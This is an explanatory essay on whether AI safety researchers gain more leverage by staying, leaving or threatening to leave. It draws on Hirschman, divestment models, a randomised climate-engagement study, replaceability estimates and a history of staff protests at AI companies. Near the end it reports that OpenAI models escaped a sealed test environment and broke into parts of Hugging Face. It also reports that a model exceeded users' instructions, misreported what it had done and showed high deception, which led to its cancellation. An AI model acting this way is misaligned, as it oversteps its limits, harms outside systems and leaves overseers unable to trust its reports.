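Hirschman thought that being able to leave gives a complaint its force, but that easy exit can also strip an organisation of its best critics. His main example of this loss was Nigeria's state railway in the 1960s, which served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance cargo such as peanuts. Hirschman argued that the trucks helped to keep the service bad, although economists would normally expect competition to force an improvement. The customers who minded most switched to road transport, so the railway lost the people who would have fought hardest to fix it. It could also withstand the lost revenue, because the government covered its deficits. An AI company with plenty of investors and job applicants could withstand departures in the same way.

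Hirschman thought loyalty could keep critics in place long enough for managers to hear them. A loyal member who threatens to leave would much rather the organisation improved, so managers have a real chance of keeping them by changing course. He described the boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because customers stop buying from a shop but promise to come back once it changes.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment written around the book's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaders should respond to dissatisfied members both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, and that problems arise in between, when leaving is possible but difficult. One plausible reason they would respond when nobody can leave is that members then have to organise. Staff at AI companies may well fall into the middle group, since a famous researcher can move within weeks while a colleague with unvested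 shares or a visa tied to the employer can't.

### When conceding pays

A company that cares only about its own costs should grant a demand if:

C < L × (p₁ − p₂)

- C is what the concession costs the company.
- L is what the company would lose if the people making the demand left.
- p₁ is the chance that they leave if the company refuses.
- p₂ is the chance that they leave if it agrees.

Suppose a group of researchers asks the company to let an outside institute test each new model before release. Agreeing would cost the company 10 units of money, and losing the group would cost it 100. Managers think there is a 30% chance that the group will leave if they refuse and a 5% chance if they agree. The expected loss from departures is therefore 30 if the company refuses and 5 if it agrees. Agreeing reduces that loss by 25 and costs only 10, so the company should agree.

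If the researchers have given up on the company and will leave whatever it does, their chance of leaving is 100% whether managers grant or refuse their demand. Managers then have no reason to agree, even though they are about to lose everyone. Researchers who would never leave give managers no reason to agree either, because their chance of leaving is 0% in both cases. A group with a 90% chance of leaving if refused and an 85% chance if granted sounds threatening, but conceding would lower that chance by only 5 percentage points.

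The chances in the formula are the managers' beliefs, so staff who would leave over an issue but haven't told anyone have no influence before they go. Managers can reduce the right-hand side without granting the demand. A retention bonus makes people less likely to leave after a refusal, and hiring in advance makes their departure less damaging. The formula treats the demand as a one-off, but a company that expects each concession to encourage another demand will include those later demands in C.

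The effect of a threat to leave also depends on its timing. Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, studied American mutual funds and found that voice is generally effective, particularly when directors are up for re-election. Staff can't vote directors out, but losing a team would probably hurt the company more at certain times, such as the weeks before a major release.

### Why very strong concern can backfire

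In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022, since revised) worked out what a conditional strategy requires of an investor. In their mathematical model, a "brown" company, one whose business always does some harm, is about to sell new shares to pay for an expansion. Before the sale, its manager can make a reform that reduces the harm but costs the company money. A responsible investor, large enough to affect the share price, then decides how much to buy.

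Under blanket exclusion, the investor never invests in the company, whatever its manager does. That raises the company's cost of capital and slows its growth. But the manager has no reason to reform, because the investor will stay away regardless. In a plain-language account of the first version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues compared exclusion to paying the manager a flat salary.

An investor with a conditional strategy buys more shares if the company reforms. This raises the share price, which rewards the manager, but it also helps a harmful company expand. Edmans and colleagues therefore thought exclusion might be better for controversial weapons, where reform can do relatively little, and conditional investment for fossil fuels, where companies can invest in clean energy.

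The manager reforms only if the difference between the two purchases is large enough to cover the cost of reforming, much as the company in the earlier example weighs the difference between two chances of leaving. In the newest version of the model, the investor can't commit to future trades, so the manager has to predict what the investor will want to do once the reform can't be undone.

An investor who cares only about profit will buy the same amount whether or not the company reforms, because the share price already reflects the cost of the reform. An investor who cares overwhelmingly about harm will buy nothing in either case, because even a reformed company does some harm and buying its shares helps it grow. That investor may sincerely promise to reward reform, but will have reason to break the promise once the company has reformed. The manager expects this and therefore doesn't reform.

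The figures in the table come from a formula for the investor's purchases in the November 2024 version of the paper by Edmans and colleagues. They are calculated for a reform that halves the harm. Concern is the weight the investor puts on harm relative to profit, scaled so that an investor at 1 has just stopped buying shares in an unreformed company. Purchases are percentages of the stake that would earn the most profit.

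| Concern about harm | Purchase without reform | Purchase after reform | Reward for reforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 1.6 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

If the manager needs a reward of 30 points to make reform worthwhile, only investors with a concern between 0.6 and 1.4 will get reform. Even then, total harm doesn't always fall, because the investor's purchases fund some of the company's growth.

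Very concerned investors can get round the problem by committing themselves in advance. For example, a fund with the British "Sustainability Improvers" label tells its clients that it will invest in companies that are improving, and it may lose those clients or get into trouble with the regulator if it backs out. When the 2024 version of the model allows such commitments, even an investor who cares only about harm can bring about a reform that is effective enough.

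This theory is about share purchases and has no data on how managers respond, but the same problem could easily arise with staff. A researcher who thinks that any work at a frontier company brings catastrophe closer resembles the investor with a concern of 2. Even if the company granted everything the researcher asked for, the researcher would still think it wrong to stay. Managers have more reason to bargain with someone who likes the job, or who would think the work worthwhile once the company met the demand. Safety staff should also find a promise to stay easier to keep than the investor in the model would, because they may reduce harm directly by staying, whereas the investor's money only helps the company grow.

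### A letter to 300 companies

*The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) reports an experiment with an index provider on what happens when someone spells out a conditional threat. The provider compiles climate-themed share indices, lists that investment funds copy when deciding what to hold. Under its published rules, a company without a science-based climate target gradually loses weight in these indices and eventually drops out. A science-based target is a plan to cut emissions that a non-profit, the Science Based Targets initiative, has checked against the Paris climate agreement. Companies usually first send the initiative a letter of commitment and then have 24 months to submit a target.

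Heeb and Kölbel started with 1,227 index companies that had not yet made a commitment, leaving out 63 very large emitters because Climate Action 100+ was already pressing them. The provider could write to only 300, so the researchers chose these at random within each country. They also registered their plan beforehand, which stopped them from choosing a more flattering measure of success later.

In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen company. The letter restated the exclusion rule and its timetable, and asked the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. Companies that did nothing would have their weight cut to zero in March 2025. Those that committed but never got a target approved had until March 2030, although one index had earlier deadlines. The other 927 companies faced the same rules but received no letter.

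After a year, 63 of the 300 companies that received the letter (21.0%) had committed to a target or set one, compared with 146 of the 927 others (15.7%). If the letter had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time. Heeb and Kölbel estimated that the letter produced 16 extra commitments. It made a company about a third more likely to commit, though the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 64%. The effect also appeared among larger companies and heavier emitters, so it was not limited to companies with few emissions to cut.

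The early gain was all in promises. After a year, 4.0% of the companies that received the letter had an approved target, against 4.5% of the others. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024, since updated) report that the letter raised the share of companies committing to a target or setting one by 6.4 percentage points within two years. They also report that it reduced companies' reported carbon emissions by about 18% after four years, and they detected no effect on the companies' value.

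The 18% fall in emissions is surprisingly large. The extra companies that committed were only about one in sixteen of those that received the letter, too few to lower average emissions that much unless they almost stopped emitting. The letter may also have influenced companies that would have committed anyway or that never did, or the estimate may be partly due to chance. Some of the fall could come from changes in how companies count their emissions.

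Because the letter went to randomly chosen companies, the experiment avoids the selection bias that makes most records of engagement hard to trust. It isolates the effect of sending the letter, but it can't show the effect of the exclusion rule, which applied to all 1,227 companies, or what the letter would have done without the rule. Heeb and Kölbel concluded that a threat of exit works better when someone communicates it than when it merely exists, and the comparison supports this. In slides for a talk in December 2025, they described engagement as making an existing threat more salient. But some chairs may just have responded to a direct request from a chief executive.

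The size of the financial threat was also unclear. Funds directly tracking the provider's indices held only about $100 million. Institutions with several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, but neither the researchers nor the companies knew how much of that money would follow the indices. Share sales usually have little effect on the cost of capital, so companies may have worried more about the embarrassment of being removed, or may have taken the rule as a sign of what other investors would soon expect.

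Heeb and Kölbel warn against applying the result to very different requests. The request they studied cost little at first, went from the leaders of one organisation to the leaders of another, and was backed by an explicit rule. A vague threat attached to an expensive demand might achieve nothing.

### What staff would need

Staff who wanted to make a similar threat would first need a demand that the company could realistically accept. Ending frontier development would eliminate most of a frontier company's business, a greater loss than any plausible number of departures would cause. Outside testing before each release, or a guarantee that the safety team's written objections reach the board, would be much easier to accept. The risk is that staff choose demands that are easy to accept because they change very little. The index provider reduced that risk by first asking for an easy commitment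 and then requiring a target that an outside body had to approve.

Staff also need to be able to tell whether the company has complied. Suppose the researchers in the earlier example judge this correctly only 75% of the time. Whether the company grants their demand or refuses it, there is a 25% chance that they will believe the opposite and act accordingly. Granting the demand then reduces the chance that they leave by only 12.5 points, instead of 25, so the concession, at a cost of 10, is barely worth making. At 70% accuracy the reduction is 10 points and the company gains nothing by complying.

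In general, the gap shrinks to 2τ − 1 times its full size, where τ (tau) is the chance of judging correctly. The same factor appears in the 2024 model from Edmans and colleagues, where an investor who sees only a noisy sign of reform must promise a larger purchase to bring it about. In the newest version, more disclosure can also backfire, because share prices then reflect the cost of reform more fully and managers gain less from reform. That effect works through share prices, so it gives staff little reason to settle for vague evidence.

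A promise to take safety seriously would be almost impossible to check, whereas anyone could see whether a company had kept a promise to publish an outside evaluator's report before each release. Staff would have to keep checking, since AI companies have already broken safety pledges, and a group that breaks up after winning can no longer threaten to leave. The climate indices guard against broken commitments. A company that commits to producing a target and then fails to do so is listed as "removed" on the initiative's public register and still faces exclusion.

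Finally, enough people have to take part. If one researcher's departure would cost the company 1 and the gap is still 25 points, that researcher's threat is worth 0.25. More than 40 such researchers would have to join before the company would gain from making a concession that costs it 10. The number could be smaller if each departure costs more when several people leave together. That seems likely, because colleagues can cover for one missing person more easily than for a whole team.

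It is hard to get many employees to join a threat to leave, because a lone objector risks their job for a small chance of changing anything. A pledge that takes effect only once, say, 100 colleagues have signed would reduce that risk. Large groups do sometimes form. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

A signature is still a weaker commitment than an index rule. An index provider's customers would notice if it ignored its own rules, while an employee can quietly change their mind when the next bonus arrives. Signing publicly makes backing out more embarrassing, and having another job offer makes it easier to follow through. The signatories also have to keep their promise to stay if their demand is met. If half the group leaves after managers grant a demand, the managers will have little reason to grant the next one.

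## How replaceable a safety researcher is

When a safety researcher resigns or turns down an offer, the company usually looks for someone else. Replaceability is how much of a worker's effect would have happened anyway because another person would have filled the job. It limits both the good a researcher can do by joining a company and the difference they can make by leaving.

### The calculation

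The gain from taking a job is:

Gain = E − p × N

- E is the good the researcher would do in the post.
- p is the chance that the company would otherwise fill it.
- N is the good the next candidate would do there.

Suppose the researcher with three job offers would do 10 units of good a year at the leader. The leader has plenty of strong applicants, so it has a 90% chance of otherwise hiring someone who would do 7. The researcher's net contribution there is 10 − 0.9 × 7, or 3.7. At the laggard the researcher would do only 6, because managers there ignore more of the safety team's advice. But the laggard has only a 50% chance of finding anyone else, and that person would do 1. The net contribution there is 6 − 0.5 × 1, or 5.5, so the researcher would make a larger difference at the laggard.

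These numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If the laggard had a 90% chance of finding someone who would do 4, the gain there would fall to 2.4. The values of E must also reflect the size of the existing team, since one more person usually adds less to a large team than to a small one.

The researcher then has to compare each gain with the best alternative. Suppose they would do 5 units of good at the independent institute, which would otherwise have a 20% chance of hiring someone who would do 4. The gain from joining the institute is then 4.2, which is less than the original 5.5 at the laggard but more than the 3.7 at the leader. Taking the leader's job would therefore leave the world 0.5 units worse off than joining the institute.

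The runner-up has alternatives too. If the researcher takes the leader's job, the runner-up might go elsewhere and do 3 units of good that nobody else would have done. Hiring the runner-up would then have added only 4 units overall, because the 3 units elsewhere would have been lost. The gain from hiring the researcher therefore rises to 10 − 0.9 × (7 − 3), or 6.4. The researcher now does more good by joining the leader than the laggard, provided that the laggard's runner-up would have done nothing useful elsewhere.

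80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision. It was responding to people who excuse harmful work by saying that someone else would do it. It points out that a job offer is some evidence that the company expects the next candidate to be worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case one more recruit increases the total work done. Both points apply equally to useful work. They suggest that p × N is smaller than the long queue of applicants implies, but don't show by how much.

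### What happens when a worker disappears

Resignations are a poor guide to how well companies replace people, because staff often leave when a company is already in trouble. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) instead uses German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at firms with fewer than 30 employees. It excludes workers who had been in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, and compares each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year.

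The firms made 0.40 extra hires per death in the first year, and 0.23 and 0.08 in the next two. The total is below one partly because some of the workers who died would soon have left anyway. A year after the death, the average firm was still about a third of a worker short. By the third year the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so small firms generally replaced the worker, but slowly.

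Replacing a worker who died was also expensive. The remaining staff's pay rose by about 0.7% in the first year, and most of the increase went to people in the same occupation as the worker who had died. Jäger and colleagues interpret this as firms paying more to keep people who had become harder to do without. They estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, whereas surveys of employers usually suggest about a month's pay. The lowest figure assumes that part of the rise in pay was for longer hours. Without that assumption, the estimates start at about 150%. At the same percentages, replacing a researcher on $400,000 would cost between $260,000 and $1.1 million, though a large AI company may well find it easier than a German firm with a dozen employees.

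Firms should have the most trouble replacing a worker where few other people do the same kind of work. Jäger and colleagues found that after a firm lost a worker, coworkers' pay rose by about €190 in such places and €120 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence on a question that matters a great deal for safety research, because the field is small.

A new hire may also help colleagues less than the departing researcher did. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Each had an average of 47 co-authors, whom the study compared with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 co-authors, that loss roughly equals the entire output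 of two to four of them.

The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the scientist's. It was no greater when the scientist had been well connected to the main government funder, so co-authors probably missed the scientist's ideas more than the connections. The study covers only stars, so it provides little evidence about a typical member of a safety team. But for a researcher whose ideas guide a whole team, E should include how much those ideas improve colleagues' work.

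A researcher's departure may also create opportunities for others. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders, who had been reluctant to challenge its leader, published more. A safety team that loses a dominant figure could become more open to other approaches, if the company is still willing to fund them.

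### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

If the people most worried about AI refuse to work for a laggard, the company has to hire from those who are less worried. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied this situation in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* by creating small job markets in a Zurich laboratory.

Their second experiment had 354 participants, who first played a game in which they could earn money by lying at others' expense. The researchers classed those who lied for gain as less concerned about morality. Participants then competed in groups of six for four jobs in each of 12 rounds by naming the pay they would accept. In one version, the job was to choose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read, and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which was very unpopular with the participants. Workers could limit the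 damage by moving 0.40 Swiss francs instead of 0.60, but this cost them 0.20 francs.

Refusing the job couldn't prevent any harm, because computer-run workers filled any post a participant left empty and always moved the larger amount. Anyone who wanted to reduce harm should therefore have tried to get the job. But the more concerned participants held a job in only 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the less concerned. One person gave up substantial earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the donations. This person seems to have objected to doing the work themselves, like George, the chemist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who is reluctant to take a weapons job that a keener rival would otherwise get.

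These refusals affected who did the work. Across this version and another in which the job did good, the less concerned workers chose the costly moral option 16% of the time, compared with 40% for the more concerned. In the calculation, N is lower when the most concerned people stay away.

However, workers in the harmful job chose the costly option 34% of the time, twice as often as workers in the beneficial one. The harmful job paid more, which may have made the sacrifice easier, and some workers may have wanted to feel better about taking the job. So someone who accepts a job that others refuse may still do some good in it. Also, unlike the harmful job in the experiment, a safety post at a laggard is meant to reduce harm, and some people may apply for that reason.

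In the experiment, the computer-run workers guaranteed that every job was done. Real employers have to attract replacements, and they seem to do it by paying more. In Swiss labour data, Schneider and colleagues found that pay was 7% to 15% higher for each standard-deviation rise in how immoral people thought an industry was. Conversely, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2022) found that workers in Sweden's most environmentally sustainable sectors earned about 9% less than similar workers in the same occupations in other sectors. Within a sector, the most sustainable firms paid 3% to 4% less than others.

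These figures could partly reflect differences between industries other than their morality. To check this, Krueger and colleagues looked at workers who had to change jobs after a bankruptcy or mass layoff. They found that pay fell for those who moved to a more sustainable sector and rose for those who moved to a less sustainable one.

They also found that firms raised pay by 2.7% in the year after bad news about their conduct. On a $400,000 salary that is about $11,000, which a frontier AI company could easily afford. If a laggard is willing to pay, a bad reputation probably won't leave many of its posts empty for long. It is more likely to lower the quality of the laggard's staff, since Krueger and colleagues found that more sustainable firms were better at recruiting and keeping highly skilled workers.

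### Pay and scarcity in AI

According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), researchers at frontier companies typically earn about $1 million a year, and the most sought-after earn more than ten times that. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years during its 2025 hiring spree.

An AI company may pay ten times as much for a researcher who is only a little better than the next candidate. Epoch AI, a research group, gives two reasons. A single model can serve close to a billion people, so even a slight improvement is worth a lot of money. And a company with limited computing power can't make up for weaker judgement by hiring more people. Suppose it can run ten large experiments. The best researcher learns something useful from three of them and a very good one from two. Hiring several very good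 researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two. N can therefore be close to E even where the gap in pay is enormous.

Safety staff are well paid too, though their pay is hard to compare with that of the people who build models. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus shares, and looks for at least two years' experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. That range excludes the shares, while Epoch AI's figures are estimates of total pay, so the difference between them doesn't show that safety work pays less.

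The clearest sign that experienced safety researchers are scarce comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but was limited by the supply of people. According to 金融界's Chinese-language account of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR has 35 staff and its top advertised salary is $503,000. If METR has money for posts it can't fill, a qualified researcher who turns it down is hard to replace and may leave a lasting gap.

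Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that if AI companies keep recruiting academics and their students, too few people outside the industry may know enough to help govern AI. A researcher comparing job offers should therefore not assume that work outside these companies has no value.

Junior staff are probably easier to replace. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded routes into AI and AI safety research for outsiders, most of which require neither a PhD nor machine learning publications. These programmes increase the number of people who could fill an entry-level post, but they can't quickly produce someone with ten years' experience.

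### Whether scarcity gives safety staff power

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than chief executives do. An accomplished AI technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Losing such people could be fatal to a company, so its leaders have to take their views seriously. The essay suggests that researchers use this power to demand board seats, formal consultation and a say in how their company tests its models.

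The essay also admits that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that some people have resigned after finding they had too little influence. It says others will take their places, "often with similar ideas". If so, a replacement would do much the same work, and a single resignation would change little at the company.

The argument is about people who build models and applies less well to safety staff. A worker's bargaining power depends on what the company would lose without them, so having scarce skills adds to it only if the company needs the work. A company that loses its best model-builders may fall behind its competitors, but one that loses its safety testers might still release its next model on schedule, or even sooner. xAI has stayed among the frontier developers with almost no safety staff, which suggests that a company can do without them, at least for a while.

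Safety staff have more power when the people who build models support them, because every frontier company needs those people and they can threaten to leave over a safety demand. Safety staff have less leverage on their own, unless the company can't release or sell its models without their work.

### Support and restraint

An investor who sells shares withdraws support from a company, even if the effect is tiny. A safety researcher who resigns may remove a restraint on it. If the researcher's tests had been delaying releases or forcing changes to them, the company could now move faster, which is the opposite of what divestment is meant to achieve. Managers who find the safety team a nuisance might welcome the departure. Shareholders who sell also remove a possible restraint, though, because they give up votes they could have used to influence the company.

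The main objection is that safety work also helps the company by making its products easier to sell. OpenAI's advertisement describes reducing frontier risks as "paramount to OpenAI's ability to continue deploying models safely". 80,000 Hours cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers regard it as a way of making models do what people want, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. On this view, when a safety researcher resigns, the company loses something it needs to grow. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk overall, but notes that people disagree sharply about which parts do.

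Many safety jobs probably both help a company and restrain it, and the company decides which part to replace. Suppose a researcher prevents 6 units of harm and causes 2 by speeding the company up, for a net effect of 4. The company values the work that helps it sell models, so there is a 90% chance that it would hire a successor. The successor would speed the company up just as much but prevent only 1 unit of harm, for a net effect of −1. The gain from staying is therefore 4 − 0.9 × (−1), or 4.9. This exceeds the researcher's own net effect of 4 because staying also keeps out a successor who would do net harm.

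The answer is different if the job is mostly support. Suppose the work prevents 1 unit of harm and causes 4, and there is a 50% chance that the company would find someone else to do the same work. The gain from staying is −3 − 0.5 × (−3), or −1.5. The researcher should leave, even though a successor might undo the benefit of leaving.

The effect of a departure also depends on whether the company waits for its safety staff to test a model before releasing it. According to the report on METR, companies might have to slow their releases if there are too few researchers to assess new models. That would happen only at companies that hold models back until someone has tested them. At a company that releases models regardless, losing a tester removes a check without causing a delay. The colleague who is thinking of resigning could look at whether the company postponed the release or went ahead without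 the tests the last time the safety team was short of people.

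## What staff pressure has won inside AI companies

A group of staff can threaten a company with a far greater loss than one resignation would cause. Since 2018, employees of AI companies have signed protest letters and occupied offices, and nearly all the staff of one company threatened to quit. They have won some large concessions, but Google withdrew the best-known one within seven years. OpenAI's staff made the most powerful threat to get their chief executive back rather than to make AI safer.

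### Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking Google to cancel the work and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 people, about 5% of the staff, eventually signed it, and about a dozen resigned.

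The letter didn't threaten a mass departure, but Google was competing hard for AI researchers and had little money at stake in the contract. Managers told staff it was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed the sales team hoped it would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, so staff got only part of the promise they had asked for.

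Staff pressure is the most plausible cause of the decision, since Google was giving up a route to much larger contracts. It's less clear how the pressure worked. The leaked emails also showed Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, warning colleagues in 2017 not to mention AI when they announced the deal. Managers were nervous about the press before anyone protested, and may have cared more about bad publicity than about losing engineers.

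Project Maven carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed what Google did much more than what the Pentagon did. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development in a time of global competition. The people who signed in 2018 had no way to enforce the pledge, and Google had shown it was willing to punish protest when it fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government.

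### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign and Altman return. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They said they might otherwise join a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

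This was very close to a textbook conditional exit. The signatories could take away nearly all of OpenAI's ability to build models. Managers and directors could believe the threat because the staff had somewhere to go together. They could also believe that the staff would stay if their demands were met, partly because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale at risk. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and he was still chief executive in late 2026.

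The letter was not the only cause, since investors were pressing for the same result and the threat to leave would have been much weaker without Microsoft's job offer. But the investors had no power to replace the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, whereas a mass departure would have left the directors controlling a company with almost no staff.

The case shows how much power AI staff have when nearly all of them act together, but it is a poor guide to what they could win for safety. The board had a duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, not to its investors, and the staff helped to defeat the only body that could dismiss the chief executive for the sake of that mission. They also stood to gain financially. A demand that delayed products, and so lowered the value of employees' shares, would probably attract far fewer than 700 signatures.

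### Protests over military use

Later campaigns against military work have been smaller and achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly over the same issue, but Google kept its defence business.

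At Microsoft, a group of current and former employees demanded that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. During 2025 they interrupted company events, camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them. In September it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but kept its other Israeli contracts. Smith credited a Guardian investigation, which had reported in August that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protesters had kept managers' attention on the issue for more than a year, but Microsoft acted only after journalists produced evidence that a customer was breaking its terms of service.

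In February 2026 the dispute moved to frontier models. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then moved to cut the company off. Google and OpenAI staff responded with a joint open letter, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

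The letter addressed a weakness of the Maven protest, which was that another supplier could take over the work. The signatories argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. That would work only if nobody knew where the others stood, so the signatories announced their own position. They did not threaten to leave if their employers agreed to the government's terms.

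OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately. It said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. Customers and outside critics had objected too, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from staff. At most, staff won better terms for a deal that the letter's signers had hoped to prevent.

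### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by AI staff so far asked nothing of their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, warned that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It said that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

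The statement called only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, a narrower request than much of the news coverage suggested. Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

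Reported signatory counts differ because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day total. The statement's website later showed 1,171, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day after publication, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324.

The website gives no totals by company. The only such figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. They put the number of signatories at OpenAI at 394, about 30% of Willison's total. Of the 20 people the website lists first, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. Most of these 20 are senior, so they are a poor guide to how the other signatories are split between companies.

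This statement differs from the Maven letter in the seniority of its signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). So staff and managers were mostly lobbying the government together, and nobody had to withhold anything.

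On 7 August OpenAI slowed the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August the company paused some of its model work. In September Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

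The statement came before all of this, but it probably wasn't the main cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August pause, both of which would have existed without the statement. One was the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. The other was a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

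Anthropic's conduct also suggests that the statement wasn't driving decisions. Its chief executive and several co-founders had signed it, yet in mid-August the company argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies moved in different directions, which seems better explained by what each had learned about its own models.

Staff may still have influenced the pause less visibly. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety people had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, though Axios doesn't give their reasons. If Freedman is right, managers were responding to the risk of resignations that nobody had openly threatened. This is an outsider's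 opinion, and OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a scandal.

Staff may also have influenced the executives before July. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, one of their group, with coining the term "pacing" while she worked at OpenAI. A few months later the heads of rival companies were using the word. An employee whose idea managers later adopt has influenced the company from within, but may never appear in accounts of staff pressure.

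Amodei developed the idea into a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies write for their own benefit. Some AI company employees also object, because they think training should stop altogether. The original request needs the support of the US government, which the signatories can't compel by refusing to work.

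### Safety teams that can block a release

Staff who sign a letter are asking managers to interrupt something that will otherwise go ahead. A safety team with formal authority over releases is in a stronger position, because a release waits until the team is satisfied or someone senior overrules it. Using that authority is still voice, but it doesn't depend on collecting signatures or threatening to leave.

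OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. A Reuters story carried in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw what it regarded as high levels of deception.

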